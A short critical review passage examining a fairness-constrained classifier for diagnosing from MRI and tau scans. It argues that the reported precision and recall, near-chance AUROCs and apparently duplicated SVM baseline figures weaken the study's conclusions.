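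The diagnoses were poor. The fair classifier's precision and recall are both 0.611 on MRI and both 0.612 on tau scans. When precision and recall are equal in a three-class task, it usually means that the researchers pooled the classes, which makes both figures equal to the accuracy. Labeling everyone normal would be right 59.7% of the time. On one of the two synthetic datasets, every method had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.54, so small gaps between groups there are little evidence about fairness in a useful classifier.

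The comparison with an unadjusted support vector machine is also unreliable. The machine's published results on MRI and tau scans are identical for all six measures, including the standard deviations, although the inputs differ. At least one set of figures was probably copied by mistake, so ordinary CCA is the only meaningful baseline without a fairness constraint.
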